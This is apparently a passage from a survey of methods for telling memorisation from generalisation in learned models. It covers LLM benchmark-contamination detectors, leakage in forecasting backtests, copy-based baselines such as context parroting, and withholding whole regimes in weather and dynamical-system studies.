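When the training data are private, a tester can look for traces of them in the model's behaviour. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a method called CoDeC, which requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. In its simplest form it has four steps:

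1. Give the model a test item x on its own, and record the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the item's tokens. A higher value means that the model is more confident.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of x, and record the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get the change in confidence, Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for every item. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is below zero.

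Showing a model an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps it with other items, because the example reveals the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset already knows these, and the extra text can disrupt its recall. The score is the percentage of items on which the model's confidence falls, so a fall on 850 of 1,000 items gives 85 per cent. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80 per cent as a warning that the model has trained on the dataset. Most unseen datasets score below 20 per cent, although some reach 60.

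In tests on models with known training data, CoDeC gave the seen dataset a higher score than the unseen one in 99.9 per cent of comparisons. But the seen datasets were parts of large training collections, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks, news and websites, so the two groups differed in more than whether the models had trained on them.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) compares the training and held-out parts of the same collections, which removes most of that difference. CoDeC flagged both parts in all 32 trials, so it was right in only half of them. A high score is evidence that a model has trained on something like the benchmark, but not that it has seen the test items. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove exposure to the dataset itself.

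Zarzecki and colleagues tested two other detectors. One, LLM Dataset Inference, checks whether the suspect items are systematically more familiar to the model than comparison items it has definitely not seen. This worked in 28 of the same 32 trials. It did worse on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, which had trained on one part of one of the three benchmarks tested. The detector found that part but also wrongly flagged parts of the other two benchmarks, probably because they differed in difficulty or style from the comparison items. It was right in 12 of 18 cases, whereas always answering "not seen" would have been right in 15.

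The third detector, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses a small language model to write the comparison items. When that model was trained on 2,000 texts, about as many as a benchmark provides, its imitations were easy to tell from the real texts, and the detector was right in 12 of 32 cases. The detector was right in 23 cases when the model was trained on nearly the full collections.

Across 25 models, the three methods gave the correct answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60 per cent. Such failures can occur because the comparison items differ in content from the suspect ones, or because the audit is too small to detect exposure (*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, 2026). A negative result from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. A developer may also hide contamination, which *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found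 to be "alarmingly easy". Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the most reliable basis for claiming that a benchmark is clean.

### Writing new items

A model cannot have seen test items written after its training ended. An early example is GSM1k (2024), which researchers wrote to resemble GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* reports that several models scored up to 10 per cent higher on GSM8K than on the new set. GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, changed the names and numbers in existing GSM8K problems, and models' scores tended to fall.

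Those models are now long out of date, and later evidence is mixed. Zawalski and colleagues ran CoDeC on more than 40 newer models and found that most scored well below the red-flag level on common benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues found signs that the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models had trained on GSM8K's practice problems, but found none for Gemma 3. They used LLM Dataset Inference, the detector that had raised false alarms on OLMo 2.

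A model may score lower on new items because they are harder, as in Recht and colleagues' image tests, so a lower score alone does not prove contamination. Researchers can check this by giving the old and new sets to models trained before either existed. If those models also do worse on the new set, it is probably harder.

New items can also fail to expose contamination if they are written the same way as the old ones. Training on one half of MuSR raised scores on the other half by about 22 points, even though the unseen half was in effect a new test. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. Problems from unpublished research are further from anything in the training data, but they are expensive to collect.

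### Holding out by date

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on what came later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It also describes a modern counterpart with the same design, trained on text from the web with the same amount of computation.

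Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the different subjects old books cover and from errors in scanning them. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human ones. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

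The researchers also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, which was created decades later. They gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. The models did far worse than those trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For example, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

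Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is hard to explain as recall of Python code, but a model given 100 attempts might find the right one-character change by luck. A stronger test would use a decoder that needs several coordinated changes and count how often the model succeeds on its first attempt.

The report calls such models "contamination-free by construction", but it also documents leaks. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of the laws passed under him. Levine and colleagues explain that later text can get in when a document has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. They had trained a program to filter out such documents, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. These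 leaks matter a great deal for a test of predicting history, but much less for the Python test unless text about programming got in the same way.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took further precautions with TypewriterLM, a smaller model with 7.24 billion parameters. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the model's training text. To teach it to follow instructions, they used answers built almost entirely from words in the historical source passages, whereas talkie's developers had used modern language models to judge talkie's answers.

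To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising each was to several models. They defined surprise as the number of bits a model would need to encode the description, divided by the description's length in bytes. Surprise rose after the cutoff for the historical models but stayed fairly flat for a modern one. An average can miss a single leaked fact, so the researchers also asked the models about individual events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests leakage. The researchers acknowledge that removing every leak from scanned historical text remains difficult.

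Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a larger successor in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents others, trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also describes ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so a tester can ask about recent events using a version that was not trained on text about them.

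### Leaks in retrospective forecasting

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Because this can take months or years, researchers often run a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events using only what people knew at an earlier date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways later knowledge can leak into a backtest in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

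The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions with a known outcome, and asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 the only possible known outcome is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, allowed this kind of shortcut. They propose using a question only if the tester could have confirmed the answer by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be true.

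Questions written from news reports after the events have a related problem, because journalists mostly report things that happened. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even simple classifiers exploited such patterns to reach over 80 per cent accuracy.

Search engines can also leak later information. Many forecasting systems search for information, so the tester limits the results to pages from before the forecast date, but some pages have the wrong date or have changed since. Even when the dates are right, a modern search engine ranks old pages using what people now consider important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the prominent results included the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. An older or simpler search program avoids this bias but may find pages that are less useful.

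The model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 identified no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit.

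Telling a model to ignore what it learned later is unreliable because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) points out, models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper instead breaks the model's explanation for a forecast into separate claims and checks the date of each. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much leakage lowers the measured error by comparing questions resolved before and after the cutoff. It adjusts for the questions' difficulty, which a tester can judge from the forecasts people made at the time.

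A simpler safeguard is to use only questions resolved after the model's release. Its parameters cannot contain the answers unless the developer updates them later. The tester still has to check the instructions that the developer adds to each conversation for newer information. Anthropic's chatbot had a cutoff of November 2024, but its instructions reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

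## Comparing the model with a memoriser

A program can sometimes predict unseen test data very well just by copying earlier data. For this reason, Won (2026) excluded a public engineering benchmark from a comparison in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*. The benchmark is a recording of a positioning machine that repeatedly follows the same path, so the output repeats every 624 samples. A program that copied an earlier part of the recording predicted the rest without error. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore not be evidence that a model had learned how the machine moves.

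A tester can allow for this by running a copier on the same cases and comparing the errors:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ copier's error)

Skill is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that is as accurate as the memoriser, and negative for a less accurate one. On the pendulum swing from 37.4 degrees, the memoriser's predicted period is wrong by about a thousandth of a second, so a model with the same error has a skill of 0 there. At 170 degrees, the memoriser is wrong by 2.74 seconds, so a model that is wrong by 0.27 seconds has a skill of 0.9. The second result is better evidence that a model has learned something, even though the error is much larger.

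### Choosing the rivals

The simplest baseline, persistence, repeats the last observed value. It is hard to beat when little changes between observations. For example, if a pendulum making small swings is filmed at 100 frames a second, predicting that each angle will equal the previous one gives an R² of about 0.999.

The next comparison is with a memoriser, which should be able to search all of the model's training data, because a memoriser with less data is easier to outperform. The tester also has to choose how to measure similarity. A memoriser that compares pendulums by angle alone will confuse upward swings with downward ones, so outperforming it is little evidence that the model has learned the dynamics. It is safer to try several measures and keep the one that works best on data outside the final test.

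Many forecasting models also receive a context, a stretch of recent observations of the system they are to predict. These models should be compared with a memoriser that copies from the context. Suppose a model trained only on small swings receives ten seconds of a pendulum released from 170 degrees. That covers just over two full swings, so the model can forecast the rest almost perfectly by repeating the last full swing (4.89 seconds). Success in a new regime is weak evidence of learned dynamics if the context already shows how the system behaves there.

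The last model to compare against is the same network with random, untrained weights. Testers often fit a simple function that predicts the quantities they want to score from a network's activations. Fitting the same kind of function to the untrained network's activations shows how much of the score comes from the function and the network's design.

### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned copying from the context into a standard rival. They had noticed that Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series, often predicted chaotic systems this way. Their program receives L observations and works as follows:

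1. Take the last D observations as the pattern to match.
2. Compare this pattern with every run of D observations in the earlier context, leaving out the final D observations so that the match is not too recent.
3. Choose the run with the smallest Euclidean distance from the pattern.
4. Output everything that followed that run, up to the end of the context, and repeat this block until the forecast is long enough.

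For example, let the context be 1, 4, 7, 5, 2, 0, 3, 1, 4, 6, with D = 3. The pattern is 1, 4, 6, and the closest earlier run is 1, 4, 7. The numbers after that run are 5, 2, 0, 3, 1, 4, 6, so the program outputs these seven and then starts again from 5.

Many chaotic systems keep returning close to earlier states, though they never repeat exactly. Copying what followed a similar earlier state can therefore predict such a system for a while. The small initial difference between the two states grows exponentially, and the copy stays accurate until that difference becomes large.

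Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 random starting points for each. They spaced the observations at 30 per Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Each program used 512 observations to predict the next 300. They compared parroting with Chronos, four other pretrained models (Chronos Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE and Moirai), and DynaMix, which its developers had pretrained on chaotic systems. Parroting had a lower forecast error than all six. It also came closest to the shape of each system's attractor, the set of states the system keeps visiting in the long run. It needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

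Parroting improves as the context gets longer, and the rate depends on the attractor's fractal dimension, d. The number of earlier states within a distance r of the present one is roughly proportional to L × r^d. The best match lies at the distance where this number is about one, so

r ∝ L^(−1/d)

The error in the first predicted step shrinks at the same rate. If d is 2, four times as much context halves the error. The measured rates broadly agreed with this formula (rank correlation of about 0.85 across the systems). Other researchers had found that language models' forecasts of dynamical systems also improve at a regular rate as the context grows. Since a copier does the same, such an improvement does not show that a model is working out the dynamics.

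Chronos did better than parroting when the context was short, probably because it can also continue a local trend. Parroting assumes that the system's statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so it is a poor baseline for a drifting system. On a simulated turbulent flow, Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than parroting over 50 steps, but the differences were small compared with the variation between forecasts. On heart recordings and electronic circuits, parroting had the lowest mean absolute error.

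Zhang and Gilpin suggest that a model that cannot beat parroting has failed to learn the system's physics. However, a model can lose to parroting without copying. Several of the models lost because their forecasts flattened out towards the average, though their losses still show that they made poor use of the context.

### Models that beat parroting

The most direct evidence of a model beating parroting comes from Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*. They simplified DynaMix step by step until only a short formula remained, which they call DynaBase. It finds the stored state c nearest to the current state z, looks up the state c′ that followed c, and predicts

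next state = c′ + α(z − c)

Suppose a pendulum is at 40.5 degrees, and the nearest stored state is 40 degrees, which was followed by 38 degrees. (A real state would also include the velocity.) With α = 0, the program copies the stored result and predicts 38 degrees. With α = 1, it keeps the half-degree difference and predicts 38.5. With α slightly above 1, the difference grows a little at each step, as it does in a chaotic system.

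On 54 chaotic systems, DynaBase generally did best among methods that included parroting, Chronos and DynaMix. The researchers also proved that parroting must end in a repeating cycle. It can only output stored states, and each one always leads to the same next state, so it eventually returns to a state it has already used. DynaBase can avoid this when α is above 1. When the researchers chose α to match each system's long-run behaviour, the typical value was about 1.01.

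DynaBase has almost no capacity to store a law of motion, because it has only one or two adjustable numbers and takes everything else it uses about a system from the recorded context. A model that beats parroting may therefore be using stored cases in only a slightly more sophisticated way, so DynaBase also belongs among the baselines. It is weakest away from the stored cases. On a model of an enzyme reaction, neither α = 0 nor α = 1 gave the right motion from starting points outside the region the context covered. Choosing α using one more short trajectory, which began outside that region, improved the predictions but did not make them exact.

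The evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model with 21 million parameters on about 20,000 artificially generated chaotic systems. It beat Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix on 9,300 systems built from systems kept out of training. The main comparison did not include parroting, which had beaten versions of all four in Zhang and Gilpin's test. Panda's very long forecasts also drifted towards the average. Chronos avoided this by copying, and beyond about 3,000 steps, a version of Chronos trained on the same systems as Panda matched the overall distribution of states slightly better than Panda did.

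*Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) reports a much wider gap. On the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, a model called Fern had a mean squared error of 1.34, compared with 54.9 for the newer Chronos-2. But Fern had been trained on the systems in the benchmark, while Chronos-2 had only the 336 observations in its context. Testing a memoriser that searches Fern's training data would show how much of the gap comes from access to those data.

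A model that does not copy may still not have learned the dynamics properly. Won compared Chronos-2's forecasts of simulated machines with the true outcomes and with a copier's forecasts. Their average correlation was 0.78 with the truth and only 0.16 with the copier, so Chronos-2 was not simply copying. Won then changed the future input to each machine, such as the force driving it. Chronos-2 predicted output changes only 0.33 to 0.80 times as large as the true ones, depending on the machine. For a simple oscillator, its error was 0.67, where predicting no change scores 1. A standard linear model fitted to the same context had an error of 0.01. A linear model is therefore also a useful comparison, because it can show that a model does more than copy but has missed a simple rule.

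### Anchored Recovery Certification

Francisco and colleagues combined several rivals in a procedure they call Anchored Recovery Certification. This is the source of the result already mentioned for TD-MPC2, the program that learns to control a simulated pendulum with a motor. The researchers trained 35 models, five in each of seven settings. Each model predicted short stretches of motion, and they scored it by

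score = 1 − (total distance between predicted and true paths) ÷ (total distance moved)

The distance between two paths is the discrete Fréchet distance. If a man walks along one path and his dog along the other, and each can vary its speed but not turn back, this is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The distance moved is the furthest that the true path gets from its starting point. A perfect simulator scores 1, and a model that predicts no motion scores 0.

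The models were compared with four alternatives: persistence, a memoriser, an untrained network, and a second memoriser that compared observations in compressed form. The compressed form came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore them. The table gives average scores for the baseline setting and counts the settings in which the models beat the best of the four alternatives by a statistically significant margin.

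| Steps ahead | Trained model | Best rival | Settings with a significant win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.465 (memoriser) | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.277 (memoriser) | 6 of 7 |
| 25 | −0.013 | 0 (persistence) | 0 of 7 |

At 25 steps, the baseline memoriser scored about −0.6. The trained model still beat it by a wide margin, but did no better than a prediction that the pendulum would not move. A comparison with the memoriser alone would have made the model look successful.

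To help interpret scores between 0 and 1, the researchers built a series of inaccurate simulators. They changed the strengths of gravity, friction and the motor in the equation of motion by increasing amounts, and scored each simulator over ten steps. The smallest changes, of at most about 10 per cent, gave an average score of 0.945. The largest, which could multiply gravity by up to 2.7, or the friction or motor term by up to 1.6, gave 0.589. The trained model scored 0.577, close to the average for the largest changes. Francisco and colleagues warn that similar scores do not mean the model has recovered a matching share of the dynamics. The Fréchet distance also only partly penalises timing errors, so a model can follow roughly the right path at the wrong speed with little effect on its score.

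The comparison with the memoriser was probably unfair. TD-MPC2 learns from a buffer of its past experience. As the paper describes it, the memoriser could search only a quarter of this buffer, and the scored stretches of motion came from the other three quarters. If the model trained on the whole buffer, as such programs normally do, its training data included the scored stretches, and it could have beaten the memoriser just by storing them. A fairer test would score both on new stretches and let the memoriser search the whole buffer.

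The steering test, in which the researchers altered the model's internal activity, gives separate evidence. Predicting no response would give an error of 1, and every setting did worse than that at ten steps. The average error was smaller at five steps (0.84 to 1.05, depending on the setting) and larger at 25 steps (1.73 to 2.27).

A model can respond and still score above 1, because a predicted response of the right size scores worse than no response if its direction is wrong by more than 60 degrees. Reporting the size of the response separately, as Won does, would help distinguish a weak response from a misdirected one. The study covers only one learning program and one simulated pendulum, with five models per setting, so it is more useful as a template than as evidence about world models in general.

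### Distance to the nearest training cases

A tester who cannot build a good memoriser can sometimes still check whether a model's outputs are copies. The obvious way is to measure how close each output is to the nearest training case. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. It labels a picture as memorised if its similarity to some training picture is above 0.9, labels it as generalised if there is no training picture with a similarity above 0.5, and leaves out the pictures in between. Such thresholds depend on the similarity measure and have to be set again for each kind of data.

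Another method needs no fixed distance. It divides the distance to the nearest training case by the distance to the second nearest:

ratio = d₁ ÷ d₂

A close copy is much nearer to its original than to anything else, so its ratio is close to 0. An output with no special relation to any one training case has a ratio close to 1. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this comparison on two AI weather models, Aurora and SFNO. They ran each model for a simulated year by feeding its outputs back in, and the ratio stayed close to 1 throughout. They did not run this test on the other seven models in the study.

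The ratio can fail to detect copying if the training data contain near-duplicates. If an experimenter recorded the swing from 37 degrees twice, a slightly blurred copy would be about equally close to both recordings, so its ratio would be near 1. Weather records have a similar problem, because the atmosphere changes little between noon and six in the evening. The tester should therefore treat near-duplicates as a single case. The ratio would also fail to detect a model that copied Europe from one day and the Pacific from another, since the combined map would not be close to either day. The tester can check the test by blurring some training cases about as much as the model does and seeing whether the ratio falls.

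Lehmann and colleagues also started the models from five different fields of random noise. Near the surface, the five forecasts differed from one another about as much as the training data vary. Higher in the atmosphere, they differed about a third as much. This rules out a model that always falls back on one memorised sequence, but not one that replays a different sequence each time.

### Training two models on separate data

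A final test compares two models of the same design, trained on separate halves of the data. Their outputs should differ if each only copies its own training cases, but agree if both have learned what the halves have in common. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) applied this test to image diffusion models in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. When the training sets were large enough, two networks with no training pictures in common learned nearly the same function and generated nearly the same new picture from the same noise.

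Comparing two models trained on separate halves of the data works well for pictures, because memorisers with different collections would produce visibly different results. It works badly for the pendulum. Suppose one memoriser stores the recorded swings from even-numbered angles and another stores those from odd-numbered angles. For a release from 170 degrees, the first copies the period of the 60-degree swing and the second copies the period of the 59-degree swing. Both predict 2.15 seconds, but the true period is 4.89 seconds. The tester should therefore build a memoriser for each half and measure how far apart their predictions are. Agreement between the two models is evidence against memorisation only if the memorisers disagree, and even then the models may share the same wrong rule.

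## Holding out whole regimes rather than random cases

The memoriser is hard to beat on the swing from 37.4 degrees because the experimenter also recorded swings from 37 and 38. Randomly chosen test cases usually have such close neighbours in the training data. If the experimenter holds out ten of the sixty recorded swings at random, about 97 per cent of the held-out swings will have a training swing within one degree. Such a test measures only interpolation, or prediction between recorded cases. Testing whether a model can predict beyond them requires keeping a whole range of conditions out of training.

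### Choosing what to withhold

The choice depends on the claim the tester wants to check, and each option has a typical weakness.

| What to withhold | Pendulum example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later times | The last five seconds of every recording | A steady swing repeats, so a copier also does well |
| Starting conditions | All releases above 40 degrees | With friction, a large swing soon shrinks into a familiar one |
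| Parameter values | All rods longer than 1.5 metres | If every training rod has the same length, the data contain nothing about the effect of length |
| A region of state space | All launches that carry the weight over the top | The remaining data may not determine what happens there |
| Extremes | The fastest 2 per cent of swings | Few test cases, so a wide margin of error |

A model of a pendulum can be much less accurate outside the range of rod lengths it was trained on. For small swings the period is 2π√(L/g), so it grows with the square root of the length. Suppose a model has instead learned a straight line through the periods at 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Between those lengths its error is at most about 4 per cent, but at 4 metres it predicts a period of 5.05 seconds when the true period is 4.01 seconds.

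A random split can put similarly extreme storms in both the training and the test data, so Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld extremes from training in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of rain in a storm over southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. Before generating any storms, they fixed a boundary separating the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from the rest, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. They removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

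This is good evidence that StormGen can go beyond its training data, but the task was easier than forecasting. The researchers told the model to produce an extreme storm and gave it 32 attempts at each one. The boundary applied to combinations, so the training data could also have included storms as long as a withheld one, or as intense, but not both.

### Attractors and basins

When a tester withholds a region of state space, the remaining data do not always determine what happens there. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) work out when the data are sufficient for systems that can settle into more than one kind of long-run behaviour.

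An attractor is the set of states that a system keeps visiting in the long run. It can be a single resting state, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Formally, the system must also never leave the attractor after entering it, and no smaller set inside it can have the same properties. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. Some neurons, for example, have one attractor in which they stay silent and another in which they fire repeatedly, and the starting state determines which one they reach.

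A standard example with two attractors is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape of two valleys with a hill between them. In a simple version with position x and velocity v,

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = x − x³ − cv

where c is a positive number that sets the friction. The ball can rest only where x − x³ is zero, which is at −1, 0 and 1. The slightest push from 0, the top of the hill, sends it down, so the two attractors are the resting states at −1 and 1. A ball released from rest at −0.5 stays in the left-hand valley and stops at −1. A recording of its motion never includes a state from the other basin.

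### What one basin can reveal about another

Whether such a recording is enough depends on what the learner assumes. Suppose it assumes that dv/dt is a weighted sum of terms from a fixed list, called a library, such as x, x², x³ and v. Each observed moment then gives one linear equation for the weights. Göring and colleagues prove that if the library contains the right terms, a single suitable trajectory from one basin determines all the weights. Any equation from the library that fits the left-hand valley perfectly is then also correct in the right-hand one.

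A trajectory may be unsuitable if it satisfies an equation made from the library's terms. For example, during any one swing of a frictionless pendulum, conservation of energy keeps ω² − 2(g/L) cos θ equal to some constant k. If the library includes ω², cos θ and a constant, a learner can add any multiple of ω² − 2(g/L) cos θ − k to the equation of motion and still fit that swing perfectly, but the result will be wrong for swings with a different energy. Programs such as SINDy usually avoid such additions because they look for an equation with few terms.

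SINDy can fail badly when its library lacks the right terms. When the researchers left out the cubic term for the Duffing oscillator, SINDy's equation was correct only near the training data, at best. They also note that SINDy fails on many real recordings of complex systems, for which the right terms are usually unknown.

Neural networks do not start from such a list, and a large enough network can approximate almost any smooth rule. For a learner that allows every smooth rule, Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules fit the training basin perfectly but have at least some fixed amount of error in another basin. To see how this is possible, take the true Duffing equation and change the force only at states in the right-hand basin, so that the ball comes to rest at 1.2 instead of 1. No recording from the left-hand basin could reveal the change. (The proof requires that no single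 trajectory in the unseen region comes arbitrarily close to every state there.)

### The Duffing experiments

The theorem does not determine which of these rules a network will learn, so the researchers ran experiments. They trained three common kinds of flexible model, 50 separate times each, on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator. The models reproduced the motion in that basin but failed in the other. The failure persisted when the researchers added more data from the first basin, but quickly disappeared when they used data from both. Models of the same design reached almost zero training error when the data covered both basins, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

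The researchers also took 20 networks that already predicted both basins well and retrained each of them 20 times on data from the first basin alone. They measured error by comparing where the true and predicted trajectories spend their time. The error stayed about the same in the first basin but rose about 20-fold in the second.

This is partly because the solution that was correct in both basins was a saddle point of the loss, so training could still reduce the loss by moving away from it in certain directions. Removing the second basin's data added more of these directions, and training led the networks away from the correct solution. The usual way of setting a network's initial weights also favours rules with only one attractor.

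None of this is evidence that the networks had memorised their trajectories. The training data contained nothing about the second valley, and nothing in the networks' design supplied the missing information. A physicist with the same recordings couldn't have predicted the second valley either without some reason to expect a cubic force.

A tester should check whether any learner can succeed with the same data before taking a failure in a withheld regime as a sign of memorisation. Mouli and colleagues' equation search succeeded on the simulated epidemic, helped by its list of candidate terms. When another learner succeeds in this way, the data are sufficient given a reasonable assumption, and the failing model lacks a suitable inductive bias. If no reasonable learner succeeds, the data probably lack the necessary information.

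### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used a withholding test on a real system to find out whether a weather model could learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones develop. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead. They made five versions of a training set covering the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks from scratch on each.

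For one version, they removed every snapshot in which the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone on a scale of 1 to 5. They also removed the two snapshots before each of these, because the last stage of training uses later snapshots as targets. This removed a quarter of the data in total. As a control, they made another version that left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong cyclones.

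The test cases were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Networks trained on the full data or the control set forecast the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures barely below 980. When the forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988, they predicted that the storm would weaken. The smaller training set cannot explain this, since the control networks had no more data.

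An overall score would not have shown the failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The results also depended on which similar storms remained in the training data. The researchers had left in storms from outside the tropics, which often have equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in dynamics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, whereas storms at higher latitudes grow from contrasts between warm and cold air.

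Removing a single ocean's strong tropical cyclones from the training data did much less harm. Networks trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and on 3 of 13 storms they performed about as well as networks trained on the full data. They had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in other oceans that also applied in the western Pacific.

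Even the networks trained on the full data had not learned all the relevant physics. Above the layer of air near the surface, a cyclone's pressure gradient nearly balances the effects of its own rotation and the Earth's. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones.

### Similar storms in other places

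An event can be unprecedented in one place but resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

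The researchers ask whether the models worked out the heavy rain from weaker storms around Dubai (extrapolation) or learned from the many equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere in the training data (translocation). To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai then dropped to just over 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure well.

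This supports translocation, but altering data is a weaker test than removing them. In the capped data GraphCast was trained on, such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain. Even a model that had correctly learned how much rain a storm brings would have learned this false limit.

### Record-breaking weather

Retraining a weather model takes a lot of computation, so other researchers test existing models on events that exceed anything on record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected temperatures and wind speeds that broke the record for their location and calendar month. Their data for 2020 include 162,751 heat records. Three AI models did worse on the records than HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, even though they mostly beat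 it on ordinary weather. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

A local record may still be within the range of a global model's training data, as the Dubai storm shows. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The AI models in that comparison give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, so the best they can do is predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a record 40 degrees, and the temperature will otherwise be 36. The average is 37, so a perfect model of this kind is three degrees too low every time the record happens. HRES instead predicts one physically possible outcome, which makes it look better on days chosen because a record occurred.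 Zhang and colleagues also compared the forecasts on days chosen using the forecast, and HRES still came out ahead, but that does not make the two kinds of forecast equivalent.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records on land were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For the AI model WeatherNext 2, it was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction closed this gap, bringing the physics-based ensemble down to 9 to 16 per cent, but the AI models still gave more accurate probabilities for records. For heat, these results count against Zhang and colleagues' expectation that models of this type would have similar trouble with extrapolation.

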